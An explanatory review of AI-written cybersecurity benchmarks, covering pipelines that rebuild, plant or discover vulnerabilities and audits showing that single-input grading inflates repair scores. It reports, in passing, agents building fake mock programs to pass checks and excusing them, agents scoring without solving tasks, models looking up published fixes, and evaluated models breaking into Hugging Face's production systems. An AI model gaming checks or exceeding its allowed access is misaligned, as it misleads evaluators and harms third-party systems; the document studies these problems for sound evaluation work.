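# Security benchmarks written by AI agents for other agents: co-evolution and the risk of circular tests

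## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A security benchmark is a set of tasks that measures how well an AI agent finds, exploits or repairs flaws in software. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools to read source code and run commands, and decides what to try next based on the output. Companies and governments use the scores to estimate how a new model could harm real systems or help protect them. People wrote most of the existing tests by hand, and most have not changed since publication.

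In May 2026, four security researchers proposed in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that AI agents should keep searching current software for flaws and turn what they find into tests for other agents (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026). They call the result a generative benchmark, a test set that AI agents keep producing and renewing. The article grew out of Schloss Dagstuhl's April 2026 workshop *Autonomous AI Agents in Computer Security*, which all four attended. The proposal takes up two paragraphs of the article.

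### One bug and the vocabulary around it

Suppose a photo viewer sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a picture's caption. Each picture file gives the length of its caption, and the program copies that many bytes without checking that they fit. Ordinary pictures open normally, but a file that gives a length of 500 bytes makes the program overwrite memory that holds something else. The viewer crashes, and a skilled attacker may be able to choose what gets overwritten and so take control of the machine.

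A flaw that an attacker can use in this way is a vulnerability. The 500-byte file is a proof of concept, an input or script that shows the vulnerability is real by triggering it. The repair, or patch, could be a single line that refuses captions longer than 64 bytes. Once the flaw is public, it normally has a CVE number, which identifies that particular vulnerability. A CWE number identifies the type of flaw, or vulnerability class. The photo viewer's bug belongs to CWE-120, copying data without checking its size. A web shop that lets any visitor open any customer's orders has a flaw of a different class, missing authorization. A benchmark can include many CVEs but few classes. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 509 tasks but only 16 classes in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, compared with 1,507 tasks and 88 classes in CyberGym, another such benchmark.

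Given a proof of concept and a patch, a grader can use an execution check, which runs the program and observes the result instead of relying on anyone's opinion. *CyberGym* (2025) uses the basic form. The agent submits a proof of concept, and the grader runs it on the program before and after the official patch. The file should crash the old viewer but not the patched one. If it crashes both, it has triggered some other fault. Patches need a further test, because an agent could stop the crash by deleting captions altogether. Vals AI therefore passes a patch only if the program compiles, the original proof of concept no longer triggers a memory error, and hidden checks give the same results as they do with the maintainer's fix.

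### Why fixed benchmarks age

Two years after the photo viewer's bug becomes public, the maintainers have fixed it, several blogs have explained it, and a new model has probably been trained on the explanations. Its score on that task no longer shows whether it solved the task by analysis or recall. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of the field, lists this contamination among the recurring threats to valid results. Meanwhile, attackers have moved on to kinds of flaws that the benchmark does not contain and the score therefore does not measure. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that intrusion-detection datasets from the 1990s remained in wide use for more than a decade, although they were obsolete within two years.

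Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure ageing most directly, in *CVE-Factory*. They built a benchmark of 190 repair tasks from recent CVEs and tested ten models on it in four agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. They split the tasks at each model's release date. Every model did worse on vulnerabilities published after its release, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one framework. Memorised fixes would explain the drop, but the records of the agents' steps suggested instead that the models were familiar with the older code and found their way around it faster. Qwen3-Coder, for example, made its first successful edit at about step 6 on older CVEs and step 10 on newer ones. Because the CVEs date from May to December 2025, the comparison has few post-release tasks for models released late in that window. The newer flaws may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

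The same researchers noticed that flaws in AI tools such as LangChain appeared often in the CVE list but were absent from older benchmarks. The number of published CVEs also rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, according to figures from the firm VulnCheck reported by The Next Web.

A fixed test also becomes less useful as agents improve. According to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), evaluations meant to last for years now saturate within months. Epoch AI reports that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were so close to the maximum that they hid a large difference in the models' ability to develop exploits. A near-perfect score alone also doesn't show whether an agent is skilled or has memorised the answers. In *PatchBench* (2026), an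 agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of an older repair benchmark, and memorised patches are one suspected reason.

Replacing the tasks may not fully solve this. Abdelnabi and colleagues also hypothesize that models can benefit from general knowledge of benchmarks, such as the usual structure of a staged hacking challenge, even if they have never seen the particular tasks. If so, a benchmark that renews its bugs but keeps its format would still give inflated scores.

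### The loop

Spelled out, the proposal runs as follows.

1. An agent, the generator, searches the latest version of a real program for a vulnerability.
2. It writes a proof of concept and runs it, to show that the flaw exists.
3. It writes a patch and runs the proof of concept again, which should now have no effect.
4. The unpatched program becomes a task. The proof of concept and the patch become the hidden answer key.
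5. Other agents, the tested agents, attempt the task, and an execution check grades them.
6. Agents that have become better at finding vulnerabilities take over as generators and produce harder tasks, and the loop starts again.

Abdelnabi and colleagues mention the search, the patch, the new task and the rising difficulty. The proof in step 2 and the grading in step 5 follow existing benchmarks. Without these two steps, the test set would fill up with bugs that a model reported but that don't exist.

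The early steps already work on serious software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. By April, Firefox's chief technology officer counted 271 fixes from a first evaluation with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

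Anthropic also reused the first batch as a test. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026), researchers asked Claude to write working exploits for the flaws, and it succeeded in two cases out of several hundred attempts. Those exploits ran only in a test environment from which Anthropic says the researchers had removed some of a modern browser's protections. This comes close to steps 1 to 5, though people managed the hand-overs and the same model was both generator and tested agent.

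*BountyBench* (2025) contains an earlier form of the idea. It notes that an agent that writes an exploit and a patch is already doing the work needed to create a new task, and that the hard part is verifying that the task is good.

The proposal leaves two questions about the loop open. The first is when to test the agents. A responsible generator has its patch published to protect users, and the fix can then enter training data, as with any other task. The agents have to attempt the task before that happens. The second is how harder tasks would make agents better, which the proposal asserts with the words "and vice versa". Somebody would have to train agents on the tasks, or at least choose between agents by their scores. Training on a task also makes it unusable as a test.

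Abdelnabi and colleagues first describe two milder remedies. A regularly refreshed benchmark works like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods is updated over time. Its makers could hold new rounds every few months, as competitions do for fuzzers (programs that feed software altered inputs until it fails), or build new tasks automatically from the CVE catalogue. Agents build the tasks in *CVE-Factory* this way, but every flaw they use has already been found and published.

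The more radical alternative is live evaluation on deployed systems, as in bug bounty programmes, where companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their running services. This provides the freshest possible targets, but an agent can do damage on a live system, and no two agents face quite the same test. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore lean towards combining a stable set of tasks, for comparison over time, with a changing set.

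### Four claims

The two paragraphs on generative benchmarks contain four separate claims, and they could turn out differently.

One argument for the proposal is that agents can keep writing tasks at a scale human experts cannot. Manual curation, in the proposal's words, is "expensive, slow, and does not scale". Luo, Zhang and colleagues cite 5 to 24 hours for an expert to turn one CVE into a task, compared with an average of 48 minutes for their agents. However, their agents started from a published description, which is a different job from searching unexamined code for a new flaw. Automating the writing also helps little if a person must then check each task.

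The proposal also rests on co-evolution, a process in which the generator and the tested agent each change in response to the other. Better agents find subtler flaws, which make harder tasks, which in turn lead to better agents. However, the generator can build tasks only from flaws it can find, so a tested agent that is clearly stronger may find all of them easy. The proposal's solution is to make the stronger agent the next generator, but this leaves no other agent that can build hard tasks for the strongest one.

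The third claim is a warning about circularity, which occurs when a test's tasks reflect the same biases as the agent it tests. For example, a generator whose training data contained thousands of explained buffer overflows and hardly any missing authorization checks would find overflows and turn them into tasks. A tested agent with similar training would also be good at overflows and score well, while the authorization flaws that both overlook would never enter the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect the tasks to become "increasingly biased", which is a stronger claim than that they start out biased. For the bias to grow, there must be some feedback between rounds, such as training new agents on the old agents' tasks.

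The proposal's last claim is that diversity across models, training data, tool configurations and sampling temperatures is essential to limit circularity, though it cannot remove it. Temperature controls how often a model produces its less likely outputs. These four kinds of diversity probably differ in how much they help. A higher temperature draws more widely on what one model already contains, whereas a fuzzer in the toolkit can trigger crashes that no model would have guessed. A second model helps to the extent that it learned from different material.

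Abdelnabi and colleagues propose all this as a research direction. They report no experiment, and their conclusion lists generative benchmarks as future work.

### Finding flaws and planting them

The proposal begins with agents that discover vulnerabilities in current code, but the early work it cites as promising is about automatically inserting new bugs into real programs. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) did this without any AI agent. The proposal describes the purpose as training bug-finding tools, but *LAVA* inserted bugs to evaluate them. Deliberately planted flaws are called injected vulnerabilities, and success at planting them is weak evidence about success at finding flaws.

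Whoever plants a flaw knows where it is and what triggers it, and can repeat the process at will to cover vulnerability classes that seem neglected. In *SecProbe*, a team of agents writes a whole program, plants vulnerabilities of a chosen class in it and builds the tests. A statistical model uses earlier results to estimate each tested agent's ability and to find the difficulty levels at which the existing tasks measure that ability poorly. The system then selects or writes tasks to fill those gaps, so the benchmark changes with the agents' results. The first set had 353 tasks in 151 classes, and the best agent solved 28.33% of them. The drawback is that a model invents both the programs and the flaws, which may not resemble real software and real mistakes.

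Existing flaws are mistakes that real programmers made in code people use. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 vulnerabilities that their company AISLE's AI system had found in projects such as OpenSSL and curl, and tested whether ten small or inexpensive models could find them again. This covers roughly half of the co-evolution loop, since people selected the cases and the results did not lead to new ones. The best model found 65. In the runs where each model first prepared a briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and none found another 11, so a flaw discovered by a capable system is not necessarily hard to find again. The benchmark helped the models by telling them which files to examine. Another model decided whether a reported flaw matched the original, without running code to check.

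Circularity also enters at different points for planted and discovered flaws. When the generator plants flaws, its habits shape how each one looks, even if a person specifies the classes of flaw. Discovered flaws are genuine, but a benchmark built from them includes only those the generator could find. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own collection, which is a sample of flaws found by a single vendor.

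### Which evidence bears on which claim

No published system appears to run the whole loop, so the evidence is indirect. Working pipelines help assess the claim about scale because they show how many tasks agents can produce and at what cost. Audits of grading are just as relevant to that claim, because agents have obtained near-perfect scores on some benchmarks without solving the tasks, and a generator could repeat that defect across many tasks.

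Research on co-evolution includes mathematical models, which state the conditions under which such a loop keeps improving, and training experiments in which task makers and solvers adapt to each other. The experiments need to measure progress against a fixed set of tasks or opponents kept outside the loop. Otherwise, a rising score could mean either that the agents have improved or that the tasks have drifted towards what the agents already do well.

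Experiments in which models take tests they wrote themselves come closest to testing circularity directly. They can measure self-bias, which is how much better a model scores on its own test than on an independent one. Whether diversity helps depends on how much the findings of different models, tools and settings differ, which can be measured without building a generative benchmark.

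## How agents turn a vulnerability into a scored task

To turn a bug report into a task, someone has to get the vulnerable version of the program running, obtain an input that triggers the flaw, find or write a patch, and gather tests that show whether the patched program still works. Agents now do much of this work. The existing pipelines differ mostly in where the flaw comes from. Some rebuild flaws that people or fuzzers found, others plant new flaws in real code, and two have a model write the program or its specification as well as the flaw.

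### The before-and-after check

Wherever the flaw comes from, the parts of a task have to fit together. Luo, Huang and colleagues spell out in *SecProbe* what this means. Suppose P is the vulnerable program and P′ the same program after the reference patch. A suite of functional tests, F, uses the program as an ordinary user would, and a suite of security tests, S, attacks it. Each suite has the value 1 if all its tests pass and 0 if not, and a security test passes when the attack fails. For the photo viewer with the caption bug, a valid task meets four conditions:

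- F(P) = 1. The viewer opens ordinary pictures, so the environment works.
- S(P) = 0. The 500-byte file crashes the viewer, so the flaw exists and an attacker can reach it.
- S(P′) = 1. The same file no longer crashes the patched viewer, so the crash came from this flaw and not from some other fault.
- F(P′) = 1. The patched viewer still shows captions, so the patch did not simply remove the feature.

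Scoring reuses the same tests. The tested agent's patch replaces the reference patch, and the agent passes if both suites return 1.

The first condition separates vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberForge* that SWE-smith, a system that plants ordinary bugs, accepts one as soon as an existing test fails. Code with a vulnerability has to pass every existing test, because real vulnerabilities survive testing before release. Proving that the vulnerability exists therefore requires an input built for the purpose, and most attempts fail at this step.

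### Rebuilding flaws from the past

The easiest flaws to rebuild already come with an input that crashes the program. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source programs, and by May 2025 it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) turns these records into tasks. If OSS-Fuzz had found the photo viewer's bug, its record would already include the crashing picture and the time the crash stopped, but not the patch.

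The pipeline looks for the fix in the viewer's history of changes. It takes the changes from the day before OSS-Fuzz declared the bug fixed, tests the one in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the fix, and repeats until one change remains. The version just before that change is normally the vulnerable one. The pipeline drops the bug if the developers' note on the change is uninformative or covers several unrelated issues. About half of the bugs fail at this stage, leaving about 1,400.

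The pipeline then builds both versions and runs the crashing picture on each. About another 15% drop out, for example because the picture doesn't behave as expected. Many of the bugs date from the time of Ubuntu 16.04, an operating system too old to run today's agents, so the pipeline reproduces the flaw in the old system, moves everything to a newer one and repeats the check.

An agent then receives the patched project and has to find, build and run the developers' functional tests. This step reduces the set from about 1,200 bugs to about 800, mainly because the agent can't get the tests to compile, finds none, or changes the build scripts too heavily. Finally, a human expert reads the scripts and logs and judges whether the tests cover the code around the flaw. The experts accepted 74%, which gave the first 615 tasks, or very roughly one for every four or five bugs that entered the pipeline.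 The benchmark has since grown to 920 tasks from 139 projects.

The expert review is also the slowest part, so for now the number of tasks depends on how much time experts have. Shi and colleagues hope that tools that record which lines of code a test runs will take over some of the review. Even so, the process already produces far more tasks than purely manual work did for BountyBench, which has 40.

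In the hardest setting, the tested agent receives the source code and a working build, with no hint about the flaw. Its result must then pass four stages: the agent's own proof of concept must crash the program, its patch must stop that crash, the developers' tests must still pass, and the patch must also stop the original crash from OSS-Fuzz. With a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 passed the first three stages on 65.9% of the 920 tasks but all four on only 22.2%. So in about two thirds of the tasks where it passed the first three, it had fixed something other than the flaw the task was built around. Some of the crashes it fixed may be other symptoms of the same underlying mistake.

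Shi and colleagues count such cases as successes, which is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can improve a program's security but awkward for a benchmark meant to grow harder. A generator may spend days finding a subtle flaw in a large program, and the tested agent can still pass by finding an easy one next to it. The task's difficulty then depends on the easiest flaw in the program, while the generator controls only the flaw it found.

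Relying on fuzzers also limits which vulnerability classes enter the benchmark. Fuzzers find a flaw when the program crashes or when a sanitizer, a checking tool compiled into the program, reports a memory error. If a web shop shows any customer's orders to any visitor, that flaw causes neither a crash nor a memory error, so a pipeline that starts from fuzzers would miss it.

### From a short description to a running program

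CVE records include such flaws, but many consist of a few sentences and some links. Luo, Zhang and colleagues use six agents in *CVE-Factory* to fill in the rest. The first searches the web for technical details. The second writes the tests, the reference fix and the task text, which is worded like a user's complaint. The third builds the environment without seeing the tests or the fix, so it cannot fake the expected result. The other three fit the parts together. One makes sure the flaw appears in the environment, another makes sure the fix removes it, and the last runs everything from start to finish. Scripts decide whether each stage has succeeded. If an agent finds a fault in a file, the file goes back to the agent that wrote it.

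Dividing the work among six agents seems to help a great deal. On a random sample of 31 CVEs, the six agents completed 90.3%, while a single Claude Code agent completed none.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues compared their tasks with 215 that experts had built from the same records for the benchmark PatchEval, swapping one part at a time. The agents' fixes passed the experts' tests in the experts' environments 95% of the time. The experts' fixes passed in the agents' environments 96% of the time, though this figure leaves out cases in which the agents' tests were stricter. The agents' tests gave the intended result in only 55% of the experts' unpatched environments, which the researchers attribute to stricter security criteria and to tests that need the complete system running. They also report that 74% of the agents' tests were at least as good as the experts', but another agent made that judgement.

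The more informative trial used 554 recent CVEs that had no expert version. The pipeline reported 499 successes, and human reviewers rejected 187 of them. That leaves 312 sound tasks, or 56% of the attempts. The published success rate of 66.2% excludes cases that nobody could have reproduced, such as those whose source code is no longer available.

The most common fault was a mock, a small imitation of the real program that contained the flaw. An agent wrote one when the real program was hard to install, and the other agents built the task around it. A mock can meet all four conditions of the before-and-after check because the same team wrote the flaw, the attack and the fix. The check shows only that the parts of a task are consistent with each other, so someone still has to confirm that the program is the real one. One agent justified a mock in its notes with the words "source program too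 complex", and the agent in charge of the final inspection sometimes accepted such excuses. The researchers later tried a separate judging model, told to ignore other agents' justifications. After they revised its instructions, it agreed with human reviewers on 500 CVEs. If it is also reliable on new kinds of failure, it could remove much of the remaining manual work.

The flaws here are past vulnerabilities, filtered before use. The CVE list gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone. The filter favours records that come with a public proof of concept, an exploit or a patch, and penalises those that need special hardware or proprietary software. A model then removes flaws that cannot be reproduced in a Linux container. As a result, flaws in routers or Windows programs are rare in the final set, even when they are important.

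*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) applies a similar method to critical and complex projects. Coding agents rebuild the environment from public reports, and a task enters the set only if the flaw appears in the vulnerable version and disappears in the fixed one. Each task also includes the latest version of the program, with all later fixes, which helps when an agent finds something its testers did not expect.

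### Planting flaws in real programs

All of these pipelines depend on flaws that someone else has already found. LAVA avoided this by planting bugs, and Lbath and colleagues now use agents to plant them, starting from 100 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz whose own tests pass reliably. The original code serves as the reference patch, so the patch exists from the start.

In one version of the method, data from fuzzers shows which functions an outside input can reach. A scoring formula then picks places where a safety check is close to the operation it protects. In the repaired photo viewer, this could be the line that rejects captions longer than 64 bytes. The agent makes one small change that weakens the check, perhaps by raising the limit to 65. It may edit only one file and may not add branches to the code. The altered program must compile and pass all its existing tests. The agent then writes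 a proof of concept, which must trigger the flaw in the altered program but not in the original.

The second version lets agents look beyond the code that fuzzers reach. It either searches for functions that resemble known vulnerable ones and models the new flaw on the old one, or has specialist agents propose places for particular families of flaws. It also traces how an attacker's input could reach the planted flaw. The verifier checks that the error has the expected type and location.

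Both versions together needed 16,172 attempts to produce 1,034 valid flaws, a yield of 6.4%. The yield was low mainly because showing that an attacker can trigger a flaw is much harder for models than writing code that looks vulnerable. In an experiment with the second version, 68.2% of the injections an agent made in a single pass compiled and passed the tests, but none came with a working proof of concept. Adding the analysis and repeated attempts raised the yield to 7.5%, while the share that compiled and passed the tests rose only to 77.6%.

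The method also affects which types of flaw appear. The version that relies on fuzzers produced 643 flaws in 15 CWE types, whereas the other produced 391 in 62. As with CyberGym-E2E, relying on fuzzers makes validation easier but narrows the range of flaws.

It is harder to establish whether planted flaws resemble real ones. Lbath and colleagues compared the functions their edits touch with those that real patches touch. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.165, while two collections of real patches differed by 0.190. By this measure the planted flaws are about as local as real ones, but it is weak evidence of whether a programmer would make such a mistake. The researchers use their flaws to train agents that repair software, where that kind of realism matters less than it would in a test.

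### Writing the program as well

*SecProbe* goes further and has agents write the program in which they plant the flaws. Given a vulnerability class, one agent studies how such flaws arise, a second designs an application around them, a third plans the attacks, and a fourth writes the code. A fifth reviews the result, but a fixed set of rules decides whether the task is admitted. The reference solution must score 100 points on the hidden tests, and the vulnerable program must score between 15 and 75. To check that the tests detect security faults, the developers also add faults to copies of the reference solution, each of which may score at most 80. A task that fails goes back for repair up to ten times, but the agents may not weaken the tests to make it pass.

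Experts gave the tasks they reviewed an average of 4.40 out of 5 and would have accepted 92% of them. Realism scored lowest, at 4.10. The programs are small, with a median of 1,009 lines of code, whereas the median project in CyberGym-E2E has over 613,000. Much of the difficulty of finding a real flaw is knowing where to look, which a program of 1,000 lines tests only weakly.

*SecProbe* is the only one of these systems in which test results influence the next tasks. It borrows its method from adaptive exams, which choose each question according to the previous answers. The chance that an agent of ability θ solves a task is

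p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the task's difficulty and a describes how sharply the task separates stronger agents from weaker ones. A task provides a²p(1 − p) units of information about the agent. With a = 1, that is 0.25 if the agent has an even chance of solving it, but less than 0.05 if it succeeds 95% of the time. The gaps that the system fills are ability levels with many agents but little information.

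Starting from the same 150 tasks, this method reached its target after 244 tasks, compared with 328 when the system generated tasks at random. The target comes from the same statistical model that steers the selection, so a second trial, on three models not used to build the set, is more persuasive. In that trial, adaptive selection needed 140 tasks to estimate ability to a given accuracy, compared with 181 for random selection. Luo, Huang and colleagues show that results can guide the difficulty of new tasks. The agents that write the tasks used the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, throughout.

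von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, leave the flaw to the tested model. Their pipeline produces new material for BaxBench, a benchmark in which a model writes the server side of a small web application. The task consists of a specification, functional tests and attacks. If the model writes a careless server, the attacks succeed. The generator therefore chooses which mistakes to look for, and the tested model either makes them or does not.

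GPT-5, which runs the pipeline, receives the names of existing scenarios and a number of endpoints (the addresses at which the server accepts requests) and writes a specification for a new scenario. Four models then write trial solutions, and GPT-5 writes the functional tests. When a test fails, either the test or the solution may be wrong. GPT-5 first corrects the solutions from the error logs, without seeing the test code, so that it does not change a correct solution to fit a wrong test. It then compares the results across all solutions and decides whether to change the tests or the solutions. If no solution ends up passing all the tests, the pipeline discards the scenario.

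The pipeline also puts the attacks through a version of the before-and-after check. GPT-5 runs an attack on one of the trial solutions and judges whether the attack gave the right answer. It then creates the opposite case by repairing a vulnerable solution or adding the flaw to a secure one, working from a written description without looking at the attack's code. The pipeline keeps the attack if it reports the vulnerable version as insecure and the other as secure.

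Generating a scenario takes about two hours and costs $3.90 on average. The researchers estimate that a person needs 15 minutes to check it, compared with three hours to write one by hand. These are the clearest time and cost figures of any system here, and they support the proposal's claim about scale.

### How well the machine-written tests match the experts'

To compare the pipeline with experts, von Arx and colleagues used it to write new tests and attacks for all 28 existing BaxBench scenarios, then ran both these and the experts' versions on the same model-written servers. The two sets of functional tests gave the same result for 80.9% of the servers and ranked the models in the same order. Some of the disagreement came from the experts' mistakes in BaxBench, where the comparison uncovered two wrong tests and two ambiguous specifications.

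The two sets of attacks agreed less closely. The pipeline's attacks found more than twice as many insecure servers as the experts' did. But among 2,227 servers that both sets of functional tests accepted, the pipeline's attacks missed 164 that the experts' attacks caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored in plain text. In most of the missed cases, GPT-5 had considered the flaw, but the refinement steps then dropped it.

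More alarms could mean more false alarms, so the researchers read all 71 attacks and found one that was unsound. In 11 of the 28 scenarios, the pipeline tested for the same flaw as the experts but more thoroughly, and in six it covered additional classes of flaw. The researchers excluded attacks that exhaust a server's memory or computing time because these were often spurious in both the pipeline's and the experts' sets. Human reviewers agreed poorly with each other on whether a set of attacks was comprehensive enough, so the evidence that each attack is valid is stronger than the evidence that the set is comprehensive.

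This comparison also does not measure GPT-5's ability to invent good scenarios, because people wrote the 28 scenarios and the pipeline added only the tests and attacks. A generator's habits would show most in the scenarios it invents. The researchers examined six of the 40 new scenarios, which cover 11 vulnerability classes, by hand and judged them to be of high quality. They also checked for self-bias by building a second set with different models, and found no systematic effect.

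### The disclosure problem

Pipelines that use old flaws avoid a disclosure problem that the full loop cannot. Shi and colleagues include only vulnerabilities that were public and fixed. Luo, Zhang and colleagues do the same, and alter the most dangerous proofs of concept before releasing them. In the full loop, a generator that searches current code would produce a task that pairs a program people are using with a file that breaks it. Publishing such a task before the maintainers have fixed the flaw would give attackers a working attack.

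Waiting for the fix before generating a task is safer for users, but the answer can then leak into training data. It is unclear how much this affects scores. Shi and colleagues compared success on flaws from before and after each model's training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 19.4% of the older tasks and 18.8% of the newer ones. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 21.7% and 13.0%. Its drop was not statistically significant, but there may have been too few newer tasks to confirm a real one. The declines in *CVE-Factory* suggest that familiarity helps, at least when the agent starts with a description of the problem.

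One option is to test agents privately before the fix appears. The generator has already written its own patch, so the grader doesn't have to wait for the maintainers. But the tested agents would then be working on a program with an unpatched flaw, and if they run on a company's servers, that company receives whatever they read. Outsiders also couldn't verify the scores until later, and there would be little time for testing if the maintainers fixed the flaw quickly.

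An agent tested on a benchmark of old flaws may still find a new one. The latest program versions in *SEC-bench Pro* would help to detect this, because an input that still crashes the newest version probably exposes an unfixed flaw, and the testers should report it. Agents may also attack systems outside the program they were given. Lbath and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that models under evaluation combined previously unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's production systems.

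Planted flaws can stay private because no user runs the altered program and nobody needs to publish a fix. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in real projects to make 250 tasks, then released 100 and kept 150 private. Each project had a real past CVE, so they made sure that an agent could not pass by reproducing the published patch for it. Scores on the public and private tasks differ by 2.7 percentage points on average. That gap should widen if the public tasks leak into training data, which would help the makers detect the leak. However, they reviewed every task by hand, so this protection did not come from automation alone.

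### The steps that are still missing

Each system covers a different part of the loop.

| System | Who finds or chooses the flaw | Who supplies the attack and the repair | What happens after scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E | Fuzzers, in past versions | Fuzzers and maintainers | Nothing feeds back |
| CVE-Factory | People who reported CVEs, then a filter | Agents | Other tasks from the pipeline train a model |
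| CyberForge | Agents that plant it | Agents; the original code is the repair | The tasks train other models |
| AutoBaxBuilder | A model chooses the attacks; the tested model makes the flaw | A model | People choose the difficulty |
| SecProbe | Agents that plant it | Agents | Results steer new tasks |
| BountyBench | People | People | Nothing feeds back |

None of the six systems creates tasks by searching current software for unknown flaws. In CyberGym-E2E and BountyBench, the tested agents already write attacks and patches for real programs, but neither system turns that work into new tasks. CVE-Factory automates almost every step after a flaw is discovered, but it starts from flaws found outside the system. CyberForge and SecProbe plant flaws instead of searching for them, and AutoBaxBuilder does not use existing programs.

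None of these systems completes the loop by having the models that train or do well on its tasks write new ones. CVE-Factory and CyberForge train models on tasks from their pipelines, but those models do not write new tasks. SecProbe adjusts its tasks to the tested agents, but does not choose its task generator by how well agents perform. Von Arx and colleagues identify a related open challenge: models can find deep flaws in existing code, but getting them to invent scenarios that require equally subtle reasoning is much harder.

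## Audits of whether such tasks are graded correctly

An execution check is the main defence against circular grading, but in the full loop the generator still chooses which inputs to run and which behaviour counts as correct.

Suppose the photo viewer copies captions in two places, when it opens a picture and when it prints one. A generator finds the first place and adds a length check there. The viewer can now open the generator's 500-byte file without crashing, and ordinary pictures still work, so the task passes the before-and-after check. Printing the file would still crash the viewer, but a tested agent that repairs only the first place gets the same full marks as one that repairs both.

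An expert who writes an answer key can make the same mistake. But an agent trained like the generator is more likely to overlook the same second place, and its error then goes undetected because it matches the faulty key. Wrong answer keys are therefore one possible source of self-bias.

Checking an answer key with the same method that produced it may not reveal its errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which agents apply written policies, traced some errors to mistakes made both when the reference answers were generated and when they were later replayed. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues describe incomplete repairs that passed the agent's own tests because another check in the program happened to reject the attack.

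Patches written by current agents would often be poor reference patches if nobody reviewed them. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* describes 6,480 attempts by AI models to repair a few vulnerabilities. The company excluded 400 in which a model appeared to look up the published fix. Of the rest, 26% fully solved the problem, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, while 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw and 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour. The attempts used nine prompt templates, some presumably less helpful than others. A generator that tests and revises its patches should do better if its tests detect the fault.

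### One crashing input is a weak test

SEC-bench contains 300 repair tasks from real C and C++ projects. For each task, the agent receives a crash report and one proof of concept, and its patch passes if that proof of concept no longer crashes the program. *PatchBench*, a paper from the University of Maryland, reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passes 97.3% of these tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and a budget of $5 per task.

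81% of the agent's patches changed a function listed in the crash report. The developers had repaired 92 of the flaws elsewhere, but 64% of the agent's patches for those flaws still changed a listed function.

A patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug that caused it, as the agent's patch did in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. Because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked, and a later part of the program crashed when it looked for the array. The developers corrected the number. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the original crash, but a similar operation still caused one, and some other inputs silently gave wrong results.

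Memorisation may also have contributed to the near-perfect score. The researchers scored how closely each agent's patch matched the developers' patch, giving 60% of the weight to the changed text and 40% to the structure and data flow of the surrounding code. They counted a patch as probably memorised if it scored above 0.75 out of 1. Averaged over three agents, 25% of patches passed this threshold, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the relevant code and could not explore the project. The researchers suggest that the fuller context helps a model recall the fix, but it could also help a model work out the same fix independently, especially for a small bug with one obvious repair.

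For their own benchmark of 213 tasks, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code so that the published patches no longer fitted. They chose flaws whose repair lay outside the functions in the crash report. Fuzzers then ran for 20 minutes per task to produce two groups of inputs. One group crashed the vulnerable program but not the correctly repaired one, and the other crashed neither. An agent's patch had to meet four conditions:

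- None of the inputs in the first group crashes the program.
- None of the inputs in the second group causes a new memory error.
- The program's output on the second group matches that of the correctly repaired program.
- The program passes every unit test that the correctly repaired program passes.

The table shows four of the eleven agents.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Also stops the related crashes | Meets all four conditions |
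|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Across all eleven agents, the average score fell from 83.1% to 45.3%, so the single-input check had inflated it by a factor of 1.83. The check also changed the agents' ranking. GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but produced slightly fewer sound patches.

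The researchers applied the stricter checks to their own tasks, which they had chosen because a repair at the point of the crash was likely to fail. The results therefore don't mean that the 97.3% score on SEC-bench would fall to 59%. The drop within the researchers' own tasks is more reliable because both gradings cover the same patches.

Comparing outputs caught 18 Codex patches that had passed every other check, and when the researchers read them, they found that none had properly fixed the vulnerability. But about 7% of the Codex patches that met all four conditions left part of the underlying flaw in place.

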